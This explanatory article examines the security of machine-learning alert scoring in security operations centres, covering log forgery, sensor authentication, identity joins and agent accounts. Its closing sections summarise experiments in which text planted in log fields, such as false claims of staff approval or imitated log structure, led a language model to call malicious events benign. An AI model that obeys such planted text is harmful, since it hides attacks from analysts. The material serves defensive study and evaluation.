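# Security properties of machine-learning pipelines in security operations centres

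## What does the pipeline do, and what must it protect?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations run their own, while others buy the service from a company that monitors many customers at once. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work into detection, analysis and response, and describes the usual levels of staff. Junior analysts sort the incoming alerts, more experienced analysts investigate those that look serious, and the most senior handle major incidents and search for attackers nobody has noticed yet.

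An alert is a notice from a detector that some recorded activity may be an attack, and SOCs receive far too many of them. In one week on a real company network, six rules of a single security tool raised 15,060 alerts (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre in Illinois whose SOC has nine members.

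Security operations centres (SOCs) receive more alerts than people can read, so they use machine learning to score the alerts and use the scores to choose which ones reach a person. This makes the scoring pipeline a worthwhile target for attackers, and it can also fail without being attacked.

### One sign-in, seven stages

In an invented example, somebody signs in to a company's payroll system at 02:14 with an accountant's account and the correct password. The company has no record of the laptop, and the network address belongs to a hotel in a country where the company has no office. Either the accountant is travelling and has borrowed a laptop, or somebody else has her password.

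The first stage is *collection*. The sign-in service records the account, the time, the network address, the outcome and the text the browser sends to identify itself. It sends this record to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers such records, known as telemetry, and raises alerts based on them. The person signing in can put almost anything in the browser text.

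*Normalisation and enrichment* come next. Different products use different names for the same thing, so the SIEM first translates the fields into one scheme. It then adds what the record lacks: the accountant's job and office, the inventory of company laptops, and anything known about the address. Mistakes here affect the later stages. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a simulation study of complete pipelines, Canale (2026) removed the device inventory from a simulated company. Each person's account and laptop then became two unconnected entities, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose by 64%.

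In the third stage, *detection*, a rule checks whether the enriched record fits a pattern, in this case an unknown device and a country new to the account. The record matches, so the SIEM raises an alert. Most telemetry never leads to an alert. In Canale's simulation, about 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 signals from detectors, and software reduced these to 85 alerts by merging signals about the same person or machine.

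*Scoring* gives the alert a number or a verdict indicating how much attention it deserves. Suppose the accountant's alert gets a low score, 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the company's accountants often travel and analysts have marked dozens of similar sign-ins as harmless.

*Routing* turns the score into an action. The alert may go into the queue, go straight to a senior analyst, trigger an automatic response such as suspending the account, or undergo automatic closure, which removes it from the queue before any analyst sees it. If this company closes every alert that scores below 0.15, no analyst will see the sign-in alert. Many SOCs would also want a closure policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model that limit what it may close. If this company's policy reserves all payroll alerts for people, the sign-in alert goes into the queue. NCSA's SOC has routed alerts by rule since 2020.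 A router there automatically handled 44.9% of the network alerts, mostly by blocking the address behind them, which still left about 13,800 alerts a day.

At 08:30 an analyst opens the alert, which starts the sixth stage, *analyst review*. She looks at the record and the score, then phones the accountant, who is in the hotel with her sister's laptop. The analyst records the alert's outcome, called its label, as benign.

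That label does not show that the rule was right to fire, since the device was unknown and the country was new. Yang and colleagues call a correct match with an acceptable explanation a "benign trigger", and found that at least 48.91% of NCSA's alerts between December 2020 and July 2022 were benign triggers. Another 27.37% came from failed attacks, and the researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 23.72%. They argue that benign triggers and failed attacks add noise to the data for any system that learns to classify alerts as either malicious or benign.

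The final step is *feedback*, in which the label goes into a store and the next version of the model learns from it. The next alert about an accountant in a hotel will score a little lower, even if a thief caused it. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) surveyed research since 2015 in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. They found that the literature lacks a formal, auditable way to feed outcomes back into the detectors without gradually suppressing too much or letting attackers create blind spots. Automatic closure makes the problem worse, because nobody would have made the phone call if routing had closed the alert. The pipeline would then have no label, or it might count its own closure as one.

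### Two kinds of scorer

The older kind is a classifier trained on past labels. It turns each alert into a row of features: the alert's type and severity, the time since the last similar alert, the importance of the machine, and how analysts decided comparable cases. It learns a scoring function from thousands of labelled rows. Ndichu and colleagues report that random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which both combine many small decision trees, are common choices because they train quickly and tolerate noisy features. In the studies they reviewed, deep networks offered little advantage on alerts in table form. The security company Sophos uses a system of this kind.

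In Canale's basic version, a language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some context from the identity tables, with an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. It returns a verdict, a confidence and the identifiers of the events it relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. Each call took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds, depending on the model, whereas the detectors took microseconds per event, so it makes sense to call a model only on the few alerts left after merging.

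Classifiers and language models have different weak points. Anyone who can alter the labels can alter a classifier, though the change takes effect only at the next training run. A language model used as supplied has not been trained on the SOC's labels, but any text that an outsider writes into a log field becomes part of its input at once. This allows prompt injection, in which text placed in the data changes the model's output. The model is also often hosted, meaning that an outside supplier runs it and the SOC reaches it over a network. A SOC that fine-tunes a language model on labelled alerts can have both sets of problems. Canale also fine-tuned a small language model on 1,208 such alerts.

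Some scorers only put the queue in order. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes a system that ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, for tens of thousands of Microsoft's customers. The system adds up weights for the components of each incident, giving more weight to components that are rare across customers. It does not decide whether an incident is real. A badly ranked incident is still in the queue, though analysts may not reach it if the queue is long.

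### Six properties

The table defines the six properties that matter here, condensing definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first three come from FIPS 199, its 2004 standard for categorising federal information systems, and the other three come from its online glossary. A tenant, in the first row, is one of several customer organisations that share a SOC or a model.

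| Property | NIST's meaning, in short | What it protects in the pipeline | A failure in the sign-in case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Keeping to authorised limits on access and disclosure, privacy included | Telemetry, alert text, labels, the model itself | Another tenant learns that the accountant is abroad |
| Integrity | Guarding information against improper change or destruction | The label store, the log records, the model file | Somebody relabels stolen sign-ins as benign |
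| Availability | Timely and reliable access to information and its use | The analysts' time, and a scorer that answers | The alert waits behind 5,000 others |
| Authentication | Verifying the identity of a user, process or device | The origin of each record, the analyst's log-in, the model's address | A forged record places her in the office |
| Authorisation | The access privileges of a user, program or process, and the granting of them | The power to close alerts, edit rules or suspend accounts | The model closes an alert that policy reserves for people |
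| Accountability | The requirement that actions trace uniquely to whoever or whatever took them | The record of each decision, with model version, policy and person | Nobody can establish what closed the alert |

Two of these properties need broader definitions to fit a SOC pipeline. Availability usually concerns machines and data, but a SOC also depends on the scarce attention of a few people, which an attacker can exhaust without taking any server offline. Integrity, read strictly, concerns improper changes, so it doesn't cover a tired analyst recording the wrong label. The label store will preserve that mistake perfectly, and the next model will still learn from it.

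### Who can break them

An outsider can feed text into the pipeline without access to the SOC, because anyone on the internet who tries to sign in creates a log entry and chooses part of its wording. Yang and colleagues counted 721,169 outside addresses behind the attack attempts that NCSA's router blocked in roughly its first twenty months. People at such addresses can fill the queue, write text for a language model to read, or repeat a pattern until it looks ordinary. Freitas and colleagues accept that such repetition could affect their own ranking system, because it estimates rarity from shared data that an adversary might flood with one component.

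An insider, or someone who has stolen an analyst's password, starts with much more access than an outsider. Either can read the telemetry, assign labels, add exceptions to rules and perhaps loosen the closure policy, and each of these actions looks like normal work.

The suppliers of the SIEM, the detection rules and the hosted model can also cause problems, even without being hostile or careless. For example, a supplier can replace a model with one that is better on average but that changes every score in the SOC overnight.

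Ordinary error may well be the most common cause, though nobody seems to have counted. The most persistent "attacker" in NCSA's records, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. Two of the eleven successful attacks there between 2018 and 2022 had set off alerts whose log entries later proved to be missing.

### Why automatic closure is attractive

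Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, and only one of them (0.01%) belongs to a real attack. If the scorer always passes the real alert to an analyst and wrongly passes on only 1% of the harmless ones, the analyst receives about 101 alerts a day, of which about 100 are false alarms.

In general, if π is the share of alerts that are real, r the share of real ones that the scorer passes on and f its false-positive rate, then the share of real alerts among those an analyst sees is

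πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.0001, r = 1 and f = 0.01, the probability that an alert is real is just under 1%. To raise it to 50%, f would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.0001. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and Ndichu and colleagues still count it among the main causes of alert fatigue.

Even if scoring leaves a hundred false alarms for every real one, it saves analysts most of their review time. At five minutes an alert (an assumed figure), reviewing all 10,000 alerts would take 833 hours, or more than a hundred eight-hour shifts, while reviewing the 101 that remain after scoring takes about eight and a half hours. The saving comes from leaving the other 9,899 unopened. A SOC that closes nothing automatically will still leave some alerts unreviewed. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which large organisations face up to 232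 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them.

Assuming that r = 1 is dangerous. A scorer that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy is not a useful measure. Ndichu and colleagues say production filters typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of malicious alerts. At one malicious alert a day, a 2% miss rate suppresses one every fifty days on average, and nobody is notified. If the attack raised other alerts, one of them may still reach an analyst. If it raised no others, it becomes a lost attack, one that the detectors found but routing left with no open alert.

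The figure of 0.01% comes from the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, who took it from the NCSA measurement. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 of 14,429,534 alerts to successful attacks, which is 0.0077% and rounds to 0.01%. Of these, 1,101 came from one break-in on a single night in November 2021, when an intruder entered a misconfigured database server and used it to scan other machines. Two other attacks account for the remaining 13. So "one real alert a day" is only an average. In 578 days, NCSA's analysts received alerts from three successful attacks, with long stretches in between when every alert they opened was, as far as anyone knows, unrelated to any successful attack.

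The count covers only network alerts from one research centre with an unusually open network, and some of the unexplained 23.72% may be attacks that nobody caught. Over the longer period from 2018, four of the eleven successful attacks set off no network alert. The definition of an interesting alert matters even more. A SOC that also wants to see failed attacks would count a quarter or more of the alerts as interesting, which would completely change the arithmetic above. The conclusion still holds for successful attacks. Without that one noisy night, the rate falls to roughly one in a million, which makes closing alerts even more tempting.

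### How good the evidence is

The evidence on alert screening comes mostly from benchmarks. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies by where their evidence came from. Nine had production or field evidence, 65 used public benchmarks or comparable simulations, and 13 relied on limited data or simplified simulation. The nine include six peer-reviewed trials with real analysts, a vendor's trial of its own product, a preprint about one organisation, and the NCSA measurement, which did not test a scorer. Members of the survey team co-wrote four of the nine. They disclose this, had colleagues without a conflict do the grading, and report that the pattern holds without their own papers, but excluding those papers leaves five studies with production or field evidence.

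Few studies test against adaptive attackers, who watch how a defence responds and try again. The survey lists some exceptions, such as work on malware classifiers and a benchmark for language-model agents, but finds that studies of triage and of language models in SOCs mostly lack such tests. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment. Claims about how these pipelines behave under attack therefore have less evidence behind them than the size of the literature suggests.

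Newer industry reports fill part of the gap. Freitas and colleagues had experts review the top of the queue at 1,000 customer organisations, and the experts agreed with 92.8% of the incidents that the system had placed in the first ten. After launch, analysts opened alert details 17.5% more often than when alerts were sorted by severity. These results come from large-scale real use, but Microsoft was assessing its own product, and opening alert details more often does not necessarily mean catching more attacks.

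### The simulation study

Canale's study follows individual attacks through a whole pipeline, from the first log entry to the analyst's queue, and counts the ones that never reach the queue. It simulates a company based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 people, 343 devices and 35 log sources, which together produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale injected 26 types of attack, including sign-ins from unknown devices and impossible travel, which are similar to the accountant's case. He wrote ten of the types only after tuning the detection rules, to see how the pipelines handled attacks that nobody had prepared for. The simulation also includes harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

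Eleven families of pipeline received identical events. Canale judged each mainly by the share of attacks it found before its false positives exceeded ten a day, a limit that stands in for how much the analysts can read. This limit greatly changes the ranking. Simple signature rules found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day, and they found none within the limit. The last step in the chain was scoring by a language model, either one of two versions of Google's Gemini or the small fine-tuned model. For this step, Canale distinguished between a model closing one alert about an attack and an attack being left with no alert at all.

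The study has considerable limits. It is a preprint by a single author, Canale, who tests the architecture from his own design essay, although he has published the code and result files so that others can check them. Unless an experiment deliberately removes something, every system keeps logs and every identifier needed to link them is present. Few real companies have such complete records. Canale calls his positive results best cases and argues that the failures deserve more weight because they appeared even under these favourable conditions. That argument is reasonable for the kinds of failure he found, but less so for their exact rates.

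Attacks are also far too common in the simulation. The simulated company, with 200 staff, faces 35 to 49 attacks a day, whereas NCSA, with more than 17,000 users, recorded eleven successful ones in about four years. In the main test of language models on their own, 65 of the 114 scored alerts were real. More than half is far higher than one in ten thousand, though the comparison with NCSA's raw network alerts is not quite fair because the scored alerts had already passed through detection and merging.

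On real logs, the pipelines found almost nothing within the budget. Canale ran them on 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1.05 billion events that include the activity of a red team, people hired to play the attacker. One alert caught some of that activity, and its evidence covered 19 of 169 cases. On a public set of host records from DARPA, the US defence research agency, one method detected all three labelled attacks, but with 109 false positives a day. No method detected any of them within a limit of ten false positives a day. Canale explains the Los Alamos result by noting that the pipelines depend on linking several systems, and those records come from only one. In those records, a red-team sign-in looks like any of the millions of times someone legitimately uses a machine for the first time.

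## How does the pipeline know who sent an alert?

Every alert rests on records that reached the SIEM over a network, and somebody may have forged them. In the accountant's case, the SIEM holds a record of a sign-in at 02:14 and attributes it to the company's sign-in server. An analyst who relies on that record accepts three claims that people often confuse:

- Origin: the sign-in server sent the record.
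- Integrity: nobody changed the record on the way.
- Truth: the events happened as the record describes them.

Cryptography can support the claims about origin and integrity, but it cannot show that a record is true, because a server can send a false one over a secure connection.

### Plain syslog

The server might send its records by syslog, a long-established way for machines to report events to a collector. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) specifies a format with a timestamp, the name of the sending machine, the name of the program and some free text. The sending machine fills in its own name, and nothing in the format proves that the name is correct.

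The simplest way to carry these messages is UDP, which sends each one as a separate packet without first setting up a connection. Okmianski (2009), in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over UDP*, warns that the receiver then cannot tell whether the machine named in a message actually sent it. The packet's network address doesn't reliably identify the original sender, because a relay may have forwarded the message. Even without an attacker, a wrongly configured machine can report under another's name.

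Okmianski also describes deliberate forgery. For example, an attacker who stops a critical process can wait for the genuine notice that it has exited, then send a false notice that it has restarted. In the accountant's case, a thief could forge a few earlier sign-ins from the hotel's country so that the country was no longer new to the account when the real sign-in arrived.

### Enrolment and mutual TLS

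To do better, the collector has to know its sensors in advance. Enrolling a sensor usually starts with a pair of keys: a private key that stays on the sensor and a matching public key that anyone may have. A certificate ties the public key to a name, such as the sign-in server's address. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Transport Mapping for Syslog* (Miao, Ma and Salowey, 2009) describes two ways for a collector to recognise a certificate. It can accept any certificate signed by an authority it trusts, often one that the company runs itself. Or it can check the certificate's fingerprint, a short code computed from the certificate, against a list that an administrator provides.

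When certificates identify senders, the pipeline depends on whoever issues them to name each machine correctly. *Mutual authentication using TLS*, part of the manual for the log-collection program syslog-ng, requires every client to have a certificate. One Identity's *Mutual authentication using TLS*, for the program's commercial edition, requires administrators to make sure that each client's certificate carries the right host identifier. If they put the payroll server's name on a printer's certificate, the collector will authenticate the printer as the payroll server.

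TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects websites, uses these certificates. In mutual TLS, the sensor connects to the collector, they exchange certificates, and each proves that it holds the private key matching its own certificate. They then encrypt the traffic and detect any change to it. A sensor that doesn't authenticate the collector may send its logs to an attacker, and a collector that doesn't authenticate the sensor may accept an attacker's data. Miao and colleagues say nobody should trust data from an unauthenticated sensor without another way to authenticate its source, especially when using it to detect incidents.

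Even mutual TLS ties a record only to the machine at the other end of the connection. If the sign-in server sends its records through a relay, the SIEM authenticates the relay. The name in the certificate also need not match the name in the message. An intruder on an office printer could use the printer's valid certificate to send records bearing the sign-in server's name, and a SIEM that checked only the name field would accept them. Comparing the two names would catch this on a direct connection, but the names legitimately differ when records pass through a relay. Identification is weaker still if a collector accepts every certificate from one authority, as Miao and colleagues allow, because this establishes that the sender belongs to the company but not which machine it is.

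### Signed messages

A signature on the records can still be checked after a relay forwards them. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes a scheme in which the sensor numbers its messages and computes a hash of each, a short code that changes if the message changes. The sensor periodically sends a signature block, a message that contains the recent hashes and a signature made with its private key. The collector checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the block. A match shows that the holder of the key signed those messages in that order, and a gap in the numbering shows that some are missing.

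The signature becomes useless if a relay shortens or reformats the message, or if the SIEM translates the fields before checking the signature. The signature also arrives after the messages it covers, which is a problem for automated triage. A detector takes microseconds, so a pipeline could score an alert, and perhaps close it, before the signature arrives. Kelsey and colleagues advise against assuming that a message is authentic until the collector has checked its signature. An attacker can also flood the collector until the waiting messages drop out of its queue unchecked.

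| Method | Origin | Integrity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain syslog over UDP | No proof | Checksums for accidental damage, no protection from deliberate changes | No proof |
| Mutual TLS | Proof for the machine at the other end of the connection | Protection on each hop, though a relay can still change the record | No proof |
| Signed messages | Proof for whoever holds the sensor's key | Protection from signer to collector | No proof |

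### Replayed and misdated records

Gerhards describes an attacker who records a machine's normal messages, removes the machine from the network and resends the messages later, so that administrators see routine activity from a machine that is no longer there. Plain syslog cannot detect this, and the attacker can update the timestamps before resending the messages.

Signing helps because the signature covers the timestamp, so changing the timestamp breaks the signature. An unchanged copy of a message repeats one the collector already holds. Kelsey and colleagues add a counter that should rise whenever the signer restarts, so the collector does not confuse message number 1 sent after a restart with an earlier message number 1.

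Clock errors can cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose the accountant signed in at her office at 17:30, and the hotel is 2,000 kilometres away. By 02:14, company time, she has had 8 hours and 44 minutes to get there, which requires an average speed of about 229 kilometres an hour. If the clock on the office system runs eight hours fast, the recorded gap shrinks to 44 minutes and the speed rises to about 2,700 kilometres an hour, enough to raise an alarm for impossible travel. A slow clock would lengthen the recorded gap and could hide a theft by making impossible travel look possible.

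"The Syslog Protocol" (Gerhards) provides optional fields to record whether a machine's time zone is known, whether its clock is synchronised with a reliable outside source, and how far the clock may be off. Older syslog messages carry neither a year nor a time zone, and a relay that converts them may fill in its own zone. A relay in another country could therefore shift every record by several hours. If the sensor signs a wrong timestamp, the signature will still be valid.

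### When an authentic record is false

If the sign-in server signs its records, its clock is right, and the SIEM checks every signature before doing anything else, then the 02:14 record has a proven origin and nobody has altered it. It contains the accountant's account name, a successful password check and browser text that matches the company's standard browser.

The server checked the password, but it copied the browser text unchecked from whatever the visitor's software sent, and that may include text aimed at a language model. A correct password shows only that somebody knew it. If a thief typed it, the statement "the accountant signed in" is false, even though the server worked as designed and the signature is valid.

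An intruder who controls the machine on which the sensor runs can do much more. If the thief has taken over the sign-in server, he can make it sign a false record of the accountant logging in from her own desk at ten in the morning, and leave out the login from the hotel. The detection rule then receives a record of a familiar device in a familiar place and raises no alert. Whoever controls a private key "can sign anything it pleases", as Kelsey and colleagues put it. Keeping the key in a tamper-resistant chip makes it hard to copy, but the intruder can still have the chip sign false records for him.

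Evidence that the intruder does not control may expose the false record. The company's firewall, for instance, may have logged a connection from the hotel at 02:14 and nothing from the accountant's desk at ten. This only works if the SOC collects records from several independent systems and compares them. We can't judge from the simulation study how well it would work against falsified records. Canale's list of faults for his simulated company includes late records, lost records, missing identifiers and planted text, but no sensor under an attacker's control.

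### Flaws in a commercial sensor channel

Endpoint sensors, programs that watch individual computers, often report to their supplier's cloud over the supplier's own channel, which customers cannot easily inspect. In March 2022, Microsoft patched a flaw in one such product, Defender for Endpoint, that let attackers spoof information passing between the sensor and the service (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. It also added a detection for suspicious communication, but an alert from that detection could mean either a spoofed device or two devices with the same ID.

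InfoGuard Labs' *Analyzing and Breaking Defender for Endpoint's Cloud Communication* (2025) describes a further weakness in the same product. The sensor sent authentication tokens, strings meant to prove its identity, but several of Microsoft's servers did not check them. Anyone who knew certain identifiers for a machine and its organisation could pose as the machine's sensor, and an ordinary user of the machine could look up those identifiers. The impostor could collect commands meant for the real sensor and return false results. In one case, Microsoft's console showed a computer as isolated from the network when it was not. The impostor could also supply false evidence to an investigation, including malicious files that an analyst might open.

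InfoGuard Labs reported the findings to Microsoft in July 2025. That October, it said Microsoft had rated them as low severity and had not committed to a fix. Manuel Feifel, who wrote the report, disagreed with the rating. Both positions have some merit. An attacker needs the identifiers first, which usually means having already broken into the machine, and the findings concern commands and investigation data more than routine alerts. But a SOC isolates a computer when it already suspects a break-in, and an analyst who sees "isolated" on the console may well close the case.

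### Matching devices, accounts and people

A sign-in record identifies an account, and an endpoint sensor's record identifies a device, but the SOC wants to know what a person did. A staff directory links the account to its holder, and a device inventory links the device to its usual user.

In Canale's simulation, these joins decide how evidence adds up. The fusion stage, which merges signals into alerts, keeps a risk r between 0 and 1 for each entity and updates it when a signal of weight w arrives:

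r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Suppose an odd sign-in adds a signal of weight 0.5 to the accountant's account, and soon afterwards an unknown program adds another of 0.5 to her company laptop. If the inventory links both to her, her risk reaches 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. Without the inventory, the account and the laptop each stay at 0.5 and neither raises an alert.

When Canale removed the inventory, fusion's false positives rose by 64%. This is slightly surprising, because splitting the evidence should mostly hide attacks. A likely reason is that one harmless episode can then raise two alerts, one for the account and one for the laptop. Canale rightly calls the identity tables a single point of failure, because the language model also relied on them. Without them, the share of attacks that survived triage by the cheaper Gemini model fell from 30% to 21%, with no change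 in false positives.

Wrong joins also cause trouble. If the company gives the accountant's old laptop to a colleague without updating the inventory, the colleague's risk is still added to the accountant's. An account shared by many people or programs links unrelated entities. In the version of fusion that lets risk spread between linked entities, Canale stops it from spreading through any entity with more than 150 neighbours. A company-wide backup account could easily exceed that limit. Even a correct match identifies the account's holder, who may not be the person using it, which is why the analyst in the example made a phone call.

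### Analysts, services and AI agents

The SOC's own staff and software also need identities. When the analyst marks the 02:14 sign-in as benign, the label store should record that she did it. If the night shift shares one log-in, the store can record only that someone on that shift did it. If a thief has her password, the store will attribute his labels to her.

Software components also need to authenticate each other. The SIEM sends the alert to a model server, receives a score and opens a ticket in the ticketing system. If the model server does not authenticate the SIEM, anyone who can reach it can submit invented alerts and study the scores. If the SIEM does not authenticate the model server, an impostor can return a low score for every alert.

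Programs usually identify themselves with a service account (an account for software) and a token that they present with each request. InfoGuard Labs found that one product's servers ignored some tokens, issued others to anyone who supplied a machine's ID, and left one kind valid for at least three months. A token that is not tied to a key also works for anyone who holds it. If the SIEM uses one token for everything, a thief who copies it from a configuration file can query the model and close tickets. Separate tokens that expire quickly would limit the thief to one connection for a short time.

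An AI agent, meaning a language model that looks things up and takes actions as well as giving a verdict, can have its own identity or borrow an analyst's. Borrowing is convenient because the analyst's account already has the access the agent needs. But if the agent closes the accountant's alert under the analyst's name, the label store will record a machine's verdict as a human one, and the next model may learn from it. The SOC also can't suspend the agent without locking out the analyst, and an attacker who takes control of the agent gets all of the analyst's access.

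Giving the agent its own identity avoids these problems and lets the SOC grant it fewer permissions than a person has. When the agent acts at an analyst's request, the record should name both the agent and the analyst. It should also name the model version, since a supplier can replace the model while the agent's account stays the same.

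## Can an attacker change a score through the alert's own text?

An authentic, unaltered record can still contain words an attacker chose, such as the browser text in the accountant's case. The SIEM passes those words to whatever scores the alert.

### What an outsider can write

Many log fields work this way. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, count the requested web address, the browser text, the body of a web request, the name in a DNS lookup (DNS is the internet's directory of names) and the username in a failed sign-in among the fields an attacker controls. Writing to them takes no account and no break-in. Other fields require some access first:

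| Text in the alert | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Browser text, requested address, request body, attempted username | Anyone who can reach a public service |
| Email headers, domain names | Anyone who sends the company email or registers a domain |
| Names of files in cloud storage | Anyone who can request or upload files there |
| Program paths, command lines | An intruder who can run programs on a company machine |
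| Justifications for emergency access, titles of code changes | An insider, or a thief with a staff account |

An attacker's text can also reach an alert indirectly. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) includes web pages and ticket comments among the things an outsider can influence. The owner of a suspicious domain can write part of an alert if the enrichment stage looks up the domain and adds what it finds.

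The text matters only if it reaches the model. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce poster at the DEF CON hacking conference, Seymour set out to catalogue which of these fields pass through a production SIEM to the AI agents behind it. Length limits offer little protection. Canale's pipeline cut the free text of each event to 400 characters, which is enough for a sentence or two.

### Imitating harmless activity

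A classifier that works on rows of features does not read the browser text as language, so an instruction there to close the alert has no effect unless the words happen to change a feature. The attacker has to make the activity itself look ordinary instead.

Suppose a classifier computes each score as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a sum of weights. The accountant's sign-in has z = −2.0, so her score is 0.12. A thief uses an unfamiliar browser, which adds 0.8, and first gets the password wrong twice, which adds 0.7. His z is −0.5 and his score is 0.38. If he copies the company's standard browser text and types the right password first time, neither weight is added and his score falls to 0.12. A company that closes alerts scoring below 0.15 would then close his. The weights are invented, but the problem is general, because the classifier gives two sign-ins with the same features the same score.

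Uetz and colleagues discuss evasion of risk-based alerting, which ranks alerts statistically and gives weight to rare and irregular ones. An attacker could repeat an action at regular intervals so that it looks like a scheduled job. Hiding completely is harder, because one step of an attack often triggers several rules at once and the ranking also depends on how alerts vary and accumulate. The attacker could also trigger unrelated high-risk alerts as a distraction.

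Every detector leaves some kind of behaviour unmeasured. *NLLog* (2026) describes one that measures which events occur and how often, but not their order. The paper acknowledges that catching an attack made of ordinary events in an unusual order requires a second detector. It also assumes that an attacker can choose values such as filenames but can't alter the fixed wording around them.

*Whetstones* (2026) describes an attacking program that adapted to a behavioural detector. The program imitated harmless behaviour and so avoided every match with the detector's models of known attack techniques. The detector's timing layer still separated it from harmless activity better than the other layers did. Flagging every program started from a command shell was not a useful alternative, because ordinary administrative scripts start programs that way far more often.

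A thief who imitates accountants by doing only what they do, at their pace, will steal less or take longer. Language models change the problem because adding a sentence to a log field takes him almost no effort.

### Four kinds of injected text

A language model receives its instructions and the alert as one stretch of text, and it has no reliable way to tell its operator's orders from a stranger's sentences. Prompt injection exploits this. Pandey and Bhujang tested it on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assumed an attacker with no account who knows that a language model will process the logs at some point but doesn't know the exact wording of its instructions. He can add four kinds of text:

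- Direct orders tell the model to ignore its instructions and call the event benign.
- False claims of authority pretend to come from the SOC's own staff, who have supposedly approved the activity.
- Imitated log structure makes it look as if the log entry has ended and a verdict follows.
- Disguised orders resemble encoded data, though the words remain readable.

Pandey and Bhujang had the model label a log, summarise it and recommend a response. They ran each task with no defence and with each of three defences. The first put tags around every field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords. The third kept the tags and the warning, dropped the filter, and restricted the output to a fixed set of labels or sentences.

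The 48 conditions combine four kinds of injected text, three tasks and four levels of defence. Each condition had 120 malicious logs and 80 benign ones, and every malicious log carried the injected text in one randomly chosen field. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log benign or advised against acting on it. For summaries, an attack succeeded if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the log was benign. The table gives success rates in per cent and omits disguised orders, which failed in every condition.

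| Task and injected text | No defence | Tags and warning | With keyword filter | With fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, direct order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelling, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Labelling, imitated structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, direct order | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
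| Response, direct order | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Response, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Response, imitated structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Direct orders never changed a label. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers now train their models to resist the familiar wording. This result is also a rough control. The model could recognise these attacks when the injected text had no effect, so poor judgement alone doesn't explain the 68% for false authority. The control is rough because a blunt order may itself have made the log look more suspicious.

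Summaries were the easiest target, probably because the model has to choose what to mention, what to leave out and how to express doubt. Under imitated structure, 96% of the summaries were corrupted, but none counted as giving an explicit benign label. A monitor that searched for the word "benign" would apparently have missed them all, although the one corrupted summary that the paper prints contains the word, which is hard to reconcile with that count. A summary that leaves out the attack may also mislead the analyst.

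### Why fixed outputs did not help more

Restricting the model to fixed outputs was meant to be the strictest defence, and it did stop the model from passing the attacker's own words on to an analyst. But in the labelling task, the attacker wants the model to answer "benign", which is one of the permitted answers. The restriction limits only the form of the answer, so the attacker's false claim can still affect which label the model chooses.

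Fixed outputs even seem to have made false-authority attacks more successful. Tags and a warning had cut the success rate to 15%, and adding fixed outputs to the same input raised it to 33%. The margins of error are about seven to nine percentage points, so the increase is probably not due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang think that when the model has fewer possible answers, its deference to the claimed authority leads it to choose benign more often. That is plausible, since a hedged answer has to become one label or another, but they did not test it separately.

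Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages overstate how well the defences work because they include the two kinds of text that mostly failed, which an attacker would not choose. If an attacker used the most successful kind for each task, the average would be about 68% without a defence, 43% with tags, 26% with the keyword filter and 30% with fixed outputs. The keyword filter would then do slightly better than fixed outputs, supposedly the stricter defence.

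The study covers one small, older model and program-generated logs. Real logs have truncated fields, parsing errors and vendor-specific formats, any of which could help or hinder an attacker. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in undefended labelling, but the rate with the real model was 0%. The study's own figures may go out of date just as quickly as that earlier research.

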